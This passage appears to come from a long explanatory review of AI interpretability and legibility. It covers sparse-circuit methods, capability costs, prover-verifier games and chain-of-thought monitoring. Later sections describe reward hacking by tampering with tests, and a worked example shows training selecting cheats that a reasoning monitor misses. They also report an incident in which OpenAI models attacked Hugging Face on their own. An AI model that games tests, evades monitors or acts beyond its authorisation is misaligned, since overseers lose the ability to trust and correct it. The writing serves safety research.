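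The third circuit keeps track of whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program gives it a value. When the name comes up again, a second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type. The three circuits differ a great deal in how tangled they are with the rest of the network:

| Circuit | Main parts | Edges linking these parts to the rest of the network |
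|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts that the description leaves out |

A person starting from the string circuit's neurons could plausibly follow all 41 edges without knowing the task in advance. The team thinks this would be difficult for the bracket circuit. To describe that circuit, they had to remove some redundant parts and strengthen others to compensate, and they warn that careless use of this step can hide superposition.

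### Whether the pruned circuit is the model's own

Pruning searches an enormous number of possible circuits for one that gives the right answers, so it could assemble a mechanism that the complete model never uses. Drori tested this with a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" if the sentence began with a man's name and "when" if it began with a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

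Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes in Drori's circuits. One node was positive for men's names in the original model but negative for women's names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the circuit for "he" and "she", an attention head that had originally picked out the name gave equal attention to every token after pruning.

Drori's most worrying experiment uses sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged ...", where the next word should be "her". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by matching the gender of the first name, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people are women, the second rule wrongly gives "him". The complete model was right in 81 per cent of such cases, so it must mostly have been using the first rule. Yet many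 of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always got these sentences wrong.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training itself works. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average values. Using averages may give more faithful circuits. With averages, choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes, so some of the apparent simplicity may come from the choice of method.

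OpenAI's check for necessity and the successful prediction about long lists offer some protection, but the team accepts that its circuits don't meet the strictest standard. Under that standard, an examiner could replace a supposedly irrelevant node's activation with its activation on any other text, or swap any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing, and neither change would harm performance.

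In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found weaker evidence for necessity in their own sparse model. On two of four tasks, disabling the circuit barely affected performance or even improved it. But only about 68 per cent of that model's main weights were zero, compared with 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also chose nodes by ranking them individually, which in OpenAI's tests gave much larger circuits than learning the switches. Their experiment shows that a sparse model doesn't automatically have good circuits, but it isn't a fair test of OpenAI's method.

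### Testing one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid choosing a task by asking what each weight does across all kinds of text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated test for this. The software sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model uses these places to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

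The software then checks both the rule and its opposite. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.3401, the rule accounts for 90 per cent of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply should then reduce the loss very little. To pass, a rule must account for at least 75 per cent of the effect, and its opposite for at most 25 per cent. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that covered nearly everything would pass without explaining anything.

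The language model proposes about 100 rules per weight, so one may fit by luck. The researchers therefore tested the best rule again on new text. In this single test, between 17 and 35 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in two dense models. The researchers then used ten separate samples of text and kept only the weights with reliably high scores. This left 15.0 per cent in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in Drori's, but only 1.5 per cent in Drori's dense model and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small public dense model.

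The headline figure for the sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent, lies between these two sets of results. Its upper end is about twice the highest robust rate, so it must include many weights whose rules aren't reliable. The robust rates are a better guide to how much people can rely on. But even these depend on which language model writes the rules, since switching to another changed the basic pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

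The remaining weights may still be readable even if the rate is low, because the rules can only refer to nearby tokens, and most concern a single token. One weight in the string-closing circuit failed badly when rules could use only the current token, because nobody can tell from a quotation mark alone whether it opens or closes a string. It passed once the rule could include the previous eight tokens. A weight that responds to sarcasm would fail in both cases, even if people could understand it.

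Even with a perfect rule, we would know when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation. Still, the gap between sparse and dense models is large and doesn't depend on pruning, so it is some of the best evidence that sparse training itself helps.

Anyone can look up individual parts of OpenAI's model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of models, has automatic labels for the model's neurons and main channels. It also recommends Weightpedia, a reference on the model's individual weights by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim. Neuronpedia's team had to simplify the Python code used for the labels, because words that weren't in the model's training data produced examples that nobody could interpret.

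### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so OpenAI's researchers don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. Leo Gao, the OpenAI paper's first author, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. A sparse model would be more useful if people could use it to explain an existing dense model.

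The team's proposal is to train a sparse model alongside a finished dense one and connect them with bridges. A bridge is a pair of small translators between the two models' activations, one for each direction, and there is one before every attention step and every neuron layer. Training adds three requirements to the ordinary loss:

- Each translator has to reproduce the other model's activations accurately.
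- If the computation starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one, the prediction should match that of the dense model.
- The same should hold if it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

Training includes only runs that switch between the two models once. A model with four layers has eight steps, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the steps to the two models, and most of them switch several times.

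The researchers tried this on two tasks. In the first, the dense model was completing a string with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark from double to single, translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of using a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a signal that distinguishes lines ending in a colon from other lines, which also worked, but less strongly.

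These tests show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the answer. They don't show that the dense model computes the answer in the same way as the sparse model, since both could represent the type of quotation mark but use it differently. For the sparse model to be a faithful stand-in, changes to it would have to predict what the same changes do to the dense model, including changes not used to train the bridge. Removing the translated circuit should make the dense model fail at that task and not at others. Training a second sparse model from a different random start would also help. If it matched the dense model equally well but used a different circuit, people could not trust either circuit without further tests.

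Training a model to use fewer connections may change how it works. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained the finished GPT-2 further so that it used fewer attention connections. On two tasks, the important connections overlapped with the original ones more than expected by chance, but only to a limited extent. The researchers consider this a natural result of reorganising the model. The limited overlap doesn't matter to someone who plans to use the sparse version, but it is a problem for someone who wants to explain the original.

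Yan and colleagues avoid a second model by replacing each weight matrix of a trained model with the product of two sparse matrices. This gives the model new intermediate units, each with few connections, and needs less than 1 per cent of the text that their sparse model was trained on. But the product only approximates the original matrix, and there can be many ways to split the same matrix. Dense models also may not need this treatment as much as people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of dense language models are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders.

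### Other ways to build in structure

Softmax Linear Units, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in another 2022 paper, limit how many neurons are strongly active at once rather than how many connections the model has. The layer takes the exponential of each neuron's input, which exaggerates the differences between inputs, then multiplies each input by its exponential's share of the total. In a layer of four neurons, if each receives 1, each outputs 0.25. If one receives 4 and the others 0, it outputs about 3.8. The layer therefore responds more strongly to a feature that uses one neuron than to a feature spread across several. But a later step rescales the outputs and can make small values large again, so some features may remain hidden in weak activity.

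Backpack models make meanings explicit instead. According to the survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues, such a model stores several fixed vectors for each word, which tend to capture its different senses. To predict the next word, it adds up the vectors of all the words so far, with weights that depend on the context and can't be negative. After "She paid the cheque into the bank", a reader could see how much the financial sense of "bank" adds to the score of any possible next word, and could predict the effect of reducing that contribution. But an ordinary transformer chooses the weights, and the explanation doesn't cover this difficult part of the computation. Steerling's explanation has much the same limitation.

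Tracr, a tool that researchers at DeepMind published in 2023, produces transformers without training them. Someone writes a program in a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and Tracr converts it into weights. For the bracket task, the program could assign 1 to every opening bracket and 0 to everything else, then average these numbers over the text. Tracr would turn the first instruction into a neuron layer and the second into an attention head. The programmer knows what every part is for because Tracr built it from an instruction in the program.

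Of all these models, only Tracr's, which are compiled from programs, are understood from start to finish, but nobody knows how to write such a program for ordinary language. Tracr is more useful for testing methods of finding circuits, because researchers can check whether a method recovers the program from the compiled model. A method that passes this test could still fail on trained models, which are usually much messier.

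### From a few circuits to a whole model

In a comment on Leo Gao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. OpenAI's experiments don't yet show how. Closing a string depends on one earlier token and has one right answer, whereas pursuing a goal may depend on everything in the conversation and could look different in every situation.

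Combining explanations of many small circuits wouldn't necessarily explain the whole model either. The explanation of the string circuit covers 9 of the 41 edges around its main parts, and the other 32 may serve other behaviours. A complete explanation also has to cover how strongly features are active as well as when, because that strength can carry information, as it does in the bracket circuit. OpenAI's researchers expect that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large and that people may need AI systems to understand them. They also allow that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

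Their more modest suggestion is to build a bridged sparse model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This would take much less work than explaining everything a frontier model does, and even a partial explanation of deception would be valuable. But developers would have to supply examples of deception to train and prune the model on, and these can leave out important cases. In Drori's experiment with the two names, pruning often found a rule that worked on all the examples but was wrong about the cases they left out. That mistake was easy to discover by writing the missing sentences about pronouns, but the missing cases of deception may be ones that nobody has thought of.

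## What legibility costs in capability

OpenAI's sparse language models, which are built to be readable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Guide Labs says that the concept module in its own readable model, Steerling, imposes only a small, fixed penalty. These penalties should be judged against how much legibility each method provides. Steerling's concepts explain the last step of a prediction, whereas OpenAI's team can follow a simple computation from the first layer to the last.

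The capability-legibility frontier is the best capability that developers can reach at each level of legibility with a given method and budget. Suppose a team trains ten models on the same budget, each with a different limit on connections, and plots every model's loss against the size of its circuits. Some models will have both higher loss and larger circuits than another model. The rest form the frontier, along which the team can lower the loss only by accepting larger circuits. A better method or a bigger budget moves the whole frontier.

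People who call legibility expensive may be making any of three claims:

1. A cost exists today, because the most capable legible model is weaker than the most capable opaque one.
2. The cost grows with scale, so legible models fall further behind as developers use more compute.
3. The cost is unavoidable, because no method could ever remove it.

The first claim can be true without the other two. A measured frontier can't establish the third claim, because it only covers methods that people have tried.

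### Constant and growing costs

Over a wide range, a language model's loss falls with training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) roughly as

loss = A × compute^(−α).

A sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast it falls. With α = 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent.

Suppose making a model legible raises A by 5 per cent and leaves α at 0.05. To match the ordinary model, developers must multiply the compute by a factor k that cancels the increase:

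1.05 × k^(−0.05) = 1, so k = 1.05^20 ≈ 2.7.

The ordinary model's compute doesn't appear in this equation, so the factor is 2.7 for small and huge models alike.

Now suppose that the two models are equally good at some small budget, but the legible one has an α of 0.045 instead of 0.05. If the ordinary model's compute grows by a factor of C, the legible model's must grow by a factor of C^(0.05/0.045) to keep up, so it needs C^(1/9) times as much compute as the ordinary model.

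| Growth in the ordinary model's compute | Extra factor if A is 5 per cent larger | Extra factor if α is 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 million times | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 1 billion times | 2.7 | 10 |

A larger A therefore multiplies the compute needed by a constant, while a smaller α multiplies it by a factor that grows with scale. At small scales the growing factor can be the smaller of the two, so its growth is easy to miss in experiments on small models.

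### Noisy data and the Rashomon set

Rudin denies any general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In her 2018 paper she gives three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

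Her explanation relies on the Rashomon set, all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses describe the same event differently. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr argued in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022) that when this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

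A short calculation shows why. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of all possible models is good, that 5,000 of the models are simple enough to read, and that these are scattered among the others as if at random. The chance that at least one simple model is good is then

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3 per cent.

If only one model in a billion is good, the chance drops to 0.0005 per cent. The argument therefore holds only if the Rashomon set is large and the simple models are not concentrated among the bad ones.

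Noise in the data makes the Rashomon set larger. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said she and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy, because noise makes the two harder to tell apart.

For example, suppose a complex model is right in 95 per cent of cases and a simple one in 90 per cent, but a random 30 per cent of the recorded answers are wrong. Measured against the records, the complex model scores 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68 per cent, and the simple one 66 per cent. If "about equally well" means within three points, the noise has brought the simple model into the Rashomon set.

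The interpretation of this result depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks recorded some answers incorrectly, the complex model is still five points more accurate on the correct answers, and the noise only makes its advantage look smaller. If the outcome itself depends partly on luck, as a new arrest does, nobody can predict that part, and the real difference is only two points. A flexible model may then lose even those two points by fitting chance patterns in its training data.

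Rudin's examples in the interview are loan decisions, criminal risk and many problems in healthcare, where she says the data are too noisy to support complex models. Her case is strong for such problems but doesn't carry over easily to language. The next word of a text is also uncertain, but developers can train models on trillions of tokens, enough to learn rare and subtle patterns as well as common ones.

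Language models may well have large Rashomon sets too. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which networks with very different internal mechanisms were equally accurate. But nobody has found a capable language model simple enough to read, and the simplest good one may still have billions of weights. Even if a readable one exists, training may not produce it, just as it didn't with the skull.

### The bitter lesson, tested on chess

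Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument that the capability lost to legibility grows. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes a pattern he saw over seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped at first. Then computation became cheaper, and general methods that could use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtook the hand-built systems by a wide margin. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

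Chess is a good test because it is almost the opposite of Rudin's noisy tables. The rules are exact, and a program can generate as many games as it likes. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves and then scores the positions that it reaches. Until 2020 its developers wrote the scoring rules by hand, with bonuses and penalties for things like material, pawn structure and the safety of the king. In August 2020 they added a small neural network to score positions, and in their own test games the program gained roughly 90 rating points. By the usual formula, the new version's expected score against the old one was

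1 / (1 + 10^(−90/400)) ≈ 63 per cent.

The developers later deleted the hand-written evaluation altogether.

Legibility made Stockfish measurably weaker, but the hand-written version was already far better than any human player. Someone who only needed a program that beats people could have kept the readable rules and lost nothing. Stockfish's developers switched to a neural network because they were competing with other programs.

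Sutton's lesson, however, is about building in human knowledge, which is different from making a system legible. Deep Blue relied on massive search, one of Sutton's two general methods, and was still legible to its engineers. Stockfish's search is also still ordinary code. Among language models, the lesson counts most against using a fixed list of named concepts, which limits a model to distinctions that somebody thought of in advance. It counts less against training a model with few connections, which builds in no knowledge of the subject and leaves the learning to gradient descent. Even a consistent historical pattern cannot show that the cost is unavoidable.

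### The price of few connections

Gao and colleagues studied the trade-off between capability and legibility in their sparse models of Python code. They measured capability by the loss and legibility by the average number of edges in the circuits for their 20 tasks. When they kept a model's total size fixed and set more of its weights to zero, its circuits became smaller but its loss rose.

Making the model wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, improved both legibility and capability. Suppose a network has a million connections. With 10,000 neurons, each neuron has 100 connections on average. With 100,000 neurons, the average is only ten, which are easier to trace, and there are many more places where training can put them.

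But the wider model also takes more compute, because the training software still stores and processes the zeros. So the improvement comes partly from the extra compute, which would also have improved a dense model. Training on more text, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This is a bad sign, because developers normally train bigger models on more text.

The team also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, the smallest GPT-2 model has about 124 million weights. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this limit and the high cost of training as open problems. It isn't clear whether the limit comes from the approach or from how the team trained these models.

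A model with 999 of every 1,000 weights at zero still takes a lot of computing power to run, because AI chips are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, zeros included. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion in the more flexible circuits that can skip the zeros. Skipping them would leave a thousandth of the multiplications, done at a sixteenth of the speed, so in theory the model could still run about 60 times faster. In practice, the team found the flexible circuits better only when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero.

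Training is harder to speed up than running the trained model. The software has to compute an update for every removed connection to find out which ones should return, so it can't skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues think engineers could solve many of these problems, but they chose to spend their time on other research. Part of the factor of 100 to 1,000 therefore exists because nobody has written faster software yet.

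They don't expect the inefficiency to disappear entirely. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that some inefficiency is unavoidable, but it applies only when the nonzero weights can be anywhere. One alternative, which some chips already support, is to allow at most two nonzero weights in every group of four, but this at best doubles the speed. They are more hopeful about dividing a model into many smaller networks and using only a few of them for each token.

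Other designs may lose less capability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that limits how many neurons are active at once instead of how many connections exist. Its loss followed a regular formula in width and sparsity, which suggests that a moderately wider model can make up for extreme sparsity. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports only a "modest interpretability tax" for a design that routes each layer through readable features. The design saves memory by computing these features with a fixed rule instead of storing a large learned dictionary for each layer. But this result was at the scale of GPT-2, and some gap in capability remained.

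### Whether the cost of named concepts grows

Of the researchers covered here, only Madsen and colleagues directly tested whether the loss in capability grows with scale. They trained two kinds of language model, one that predicts a token at a time and one that fills in masked tokens, each with and without the concept module. They estimated the exponent α for all four groups and concluded that the module shifts the exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and that the loss doesn't grow.

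Surprisingly, α rose with concepts, from 0.060 to 0.070 in the models that predict one token at a time and from 0.053 to 0.072 in the others. By the formula above, a larger α means the legible models catch up as compute grows and eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

Madsen and colleagues don't claim this, and they give a good reason for the steeper curves. Every model had the same library of concepts, so the concept module made up about 89 per cent of the weights in the smallest models but only about 4 per cent in Steerling. The small models were therefore unusually bad for their compute, which makes the later improvement look fast. Once the module is a small part of the model, this source of improvement is mostly gone. The true α at large scale could therefore be larger than, equal to or smaller than that of ordinary models.

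Extending the simple formula to Steerling's training compute predicts a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72, so the steep curve clearly didn't continue that far. A second formula, with a minimum below which the loss can't fall, predicted 2.61. This is much closer, but at α = 0.05 the remaining 4 per cent gap would still correspond to more than a twofold difference in compute.

Under the second formula, adding concepts lowers the estimated minimum from 1.86 to 1.19 in the models that predict one token at a time. The text is no more predictable than before, so the drop probably reflects how little the data constrain the estimate. The 90 per cent interval for the 1.19 estimate runs from 0.49 to 1.59.

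The models compared were trained with between 6 × 10^18 and about 3 × 10^20 operations, a range of about 50-fold rather than the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues give in their summary. Steerling used far more, about 7.6 × 10^22, but their scaling analysis has no model of that size without concepts. Comparing Steerling with such a model, trained on the same data, would be the best test of how much the module reduces capability.

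The result is evidence that the capability loss from this design doesn't grow within the tested range. It doesn't show that the loss stays constant beyond that range.

The concept module's share of the weights will shrink as models get wider if the library stays the same size, because doubling a model's width doubles the module but roughly quadruples each transformer layer. But Guide Labs wants to reach millions of concepts. In Steerling, each named concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one for its direction. A million named concepts stored this way would need about 8.2 billion weights, roughly as many as all of Steerling has now. The compute figures also leave out the labelling of more than a trillion tokens.

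Steerling's test scores are harder to interpret. Madsen and colleagues compare it with open models of similar size, which took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train:

| Model | Average on seven tests, before instruction training | Average on six tests, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
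| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scores about 11 per cent below the average of the other six models, close to the 10 per cent that the company reports. Afterwards it scores about 26 per cent below the average of the remaining five, though some of the tests are different. LLaDA, the model most similar to Steerling because it also fills in masked tokens, scores clearly higher than Steerling both times.

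These differences could overstate how much legibility reduces capability, because Steerling had less compute than its rivals and its training text contained little mathematics and code, which has nothing to do with concepts. They could also understate it, because the comparison leaves out the version of Steerling without a residual, which was more legible but much less capable. Teaching the model to respond to steering did not visibly reduce its capability. In a controlled comparison, its average on five tests stayed at 52 per cent.

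### How competition enlarges a small cost

A developer who only needs a system that is good enough can accept a small loss in capability. The same loss matters much more when the reward goes to whoever has the best system. The new Stockfish has an expected score of 63 per cent against the old version in a single game, but over a match of 100 games it would finish ahead more than 99 per cent of the time.

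The same can happen between AI companies. Suppose the leading company's compute quadruples every year, and a rival with the same budget builds legible models that need 2.7 times as much compute. The rival's models will always be about eight months behind. If they needed 100 times as much compute, they would be more than three years behind, and with 1,000 times as much, about five years. If most customers choose the best available model, the rival earns less and can afford less compute, so even a constant compute multiple can lead to a growing gap.

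Any loss of capability from legibility puts pressure on companies that would prefer legible models. Two companies might both prefer that neither build opaque systems, yet each can gain by switching to them while the other does not. A rule that applies to both would remove this advantage and leave only the shared delay, provided that no competitor can ignore the rule.

Developers can also give up less capability by making a system legible only where it matters most. If only the part that chooses actions has to be readable, a method that needs 100 times as much compute might be practical, because that part could be small. But nobody has shown that developers can separate this part from the rest of a language model.

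Some buyers want legibility for its own sake. A bank that must give reasons for rejecting a loan may prefer a slightly less accurate model that it can explain. But this demand helps only models that explain what the bank has to justify, and a convincing but unfaithful explanation may satisfy it.

### When legibility pays for itself

Legibility can also increase capability, by helping people find mistakes. Rudin told Scallan about her work with Con Edison, which runs New York's power grid. The company wanted to use barely readable trouble tickets, cable records going back to the 1880s, and many undocumented tables to predict which parts of the grid needed repair. Rudin first tried an opaque model, but its suggested repairs made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could read them and point out errors in both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose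 well above that of the opaque models.

This is her own account of one project. The opaque models might have done just as well if they had also been trained on the corrected data, but it was the readable models that helped people correct it.

Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a legible one in 12 per cent. The legible model ends up more accurate if reading it helps people remove more than a sixth of its errors, and if the opaque model's developers can't find the same errors in some other way. This is most likely when the data are messy and experts can recognise a wrong rule, as the power engineers could.

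The evidence is thinner for language models. Zhang and colleagues argue that opacity severely limits how well developers can debug and improve them. This is plausible, but Steerling's training shows how much developers can learn without reading a model. Madsen and colleagues noticed four problems in the first stage. Scores on two general tests fell, mathematics and code were weak, the model didn't respond reliably to steering, and the named and unnamed concepts began to overlap. Only the overlap showed up in the interpretability metrics, while ordinary tests or trials of steering revealed the other three.

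The team also found the cause of the falling scores without reading concepts. They compared the scores with the training schedule and saw that the decline began when the software was hiding about half of the tokens, a share that was rising to 80 per cent. A short experiment supported the explanation that hiding too many tokens lowered the scores. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 41.6 per cent after further training with a mixture of masking levels, but 28.0 per cent when the software kept hiding about 80 per cent of the tokens.

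## Keeping a system legible as training continues

The overlap between Steerling's named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled during instruction training, although Guide Labs had designed the model to keep the two kinds separate. Developers train most language models in several phases and update them after release, so a description of a model's parts that was accurate when written may be wrong a few months later.

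A system is harder to keep legible when developers use something readable, such as a chain of thought or the output of a probe, to decide what training rewards. The model can then score better by behaving better, or by behaving as before without showing it. In the second case, people are left with a reassuring signal that no longer means anything.

Much of today's training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, software scores each one, and the weights shift to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard programming tasks. In 500 it works honestly and passes the tests one time in five. In the other 500 it cheats by tampering with the tests, and always passes. A monitor reads its written reasoning and catches 475 of the cheats, but the other 25 never mention cheating. Training rewards every attempt that passes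 without a flag, which means 100 honest attempts and 25 silent cheats. If each new round of attempts has the same mix as the rewarded attempts of the round before, the mix changes quickly:

| Rewarded attempts | Honest | Silent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Round 2 | 44% | 56% |
| Round 3 | 14% | 86% |

The penalty first cuts cheating from 50 to 20 per cent, but cheating then rises to 86 per cent while the monitor flags nothing. If honest attempts passed as often as cheats, silent cheating would stay at about 5 per cent. So the damage depends on how much the monitor misses at the start, how much reward the bad behaviour brings, and how long training continues.

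### Why written reasoning is legible at all

Each layer of a transformer can use what earlier layers computed, at the same token or at previous ones, but not what later layers computed. To return a result from the last layer to the first, the model has to output it as a token and read it again as input.

Suppose each of a model's 60 layers can carry out one step of a calculation. If a calculation has 200 steps and each depends on the one before, the model needs at least four passes through its layers and has to write something down at least three times. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks.

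This argument shows that some of the reasoning has to be in the text, but not that people can understand that reasoning. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words in roughly their usual sense, because the models learned to write from human text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning from habit when they don't need to, and training can remove that habit without making them worse at the task.

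Developers train reasoning models to think at length before answering, and usually base the reward on the final result. Training changes the chain of thought only in ways that improve that result, so the chain of thought can contain intentions that the model would lose reward for showing in its answer. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. An OpenAI monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning and actions was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

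Written reasoning is also useful after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford pointed out that reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

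### Prover-verifier games

Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't keep its text readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

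To prevent this, the researchers set up a game between a small verifier model and a much larger prover model. The verifier scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful, by writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, by writing wrong solutions that convince it. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, then train the prover against it.

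Suppose the verifier gives four solutions to the same problem scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The software subtracts the average, 0.5, and computes the rewards as follows:

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward for a helpful prover | Reward for a sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct but unconvincing, and a helpful prover gets the same penalty for it as for one that is wrong and unconvincing. This pushes the prover towards solutions that the verifier can check, but it may also discourage effective methods that are hard to follow.

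By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover was also much more accurate than the original model, but less accurate than the one Kirchner and colleagues had rewarded only for correct answers. They call this shortfall a legibility tax.

The game worked with smaller verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When it had as much compute as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

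The method needs problems with known answers, and it makes a solution checkable without showing how the model found it. A prover could reach the answer one way and write up a different one. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the accuracy lost to legibility training by separating the chain of thought from the proof of correctness. The model could then think in whatever form works best and write a clear proof afterwards. That might make answers checkable with much less loss of accuracy, but training would no longer push the model to keep its reasoning readable.

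### How the legibility of reasoning can disappear

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile. As developers use more reinforcement learning, a smaller share of the training comes from human text, and the model's reasoning may drift from ordinary language. Developers may also reward the chain of thought for being short, polite or logically valid, which can make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision.

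Pressure can also be indirect. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can make the reasoning look good too. Even if developers use a monitor only to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, doing this over many training runs could favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

A different architecture could remove the need to write. Kahn reports that OpenAI used "recurrent depth" in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A model with recurrent depth sends information through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. If the 60-layer model above ran 20 of its layers four times, it could do 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 steps per pass. The 200-step calculation would then take two passes, and the model would need to write only once.

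Such models are attractive because studies have found that they can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and some of his colleagues told critics that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might go further.

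Korbak and colleagues think that some forms of supervising a model's reasoning might improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of legibility. But developers can only judge this if they measure the loss. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy method, a prompt with which any capable language model can rate a chain of thought's legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer).

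### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning. In the tests, Astra does a task and a second model reads its chain of thought, then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor detects by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent would get 0.72, while one that flags everything would get 0 because it clears no cases.

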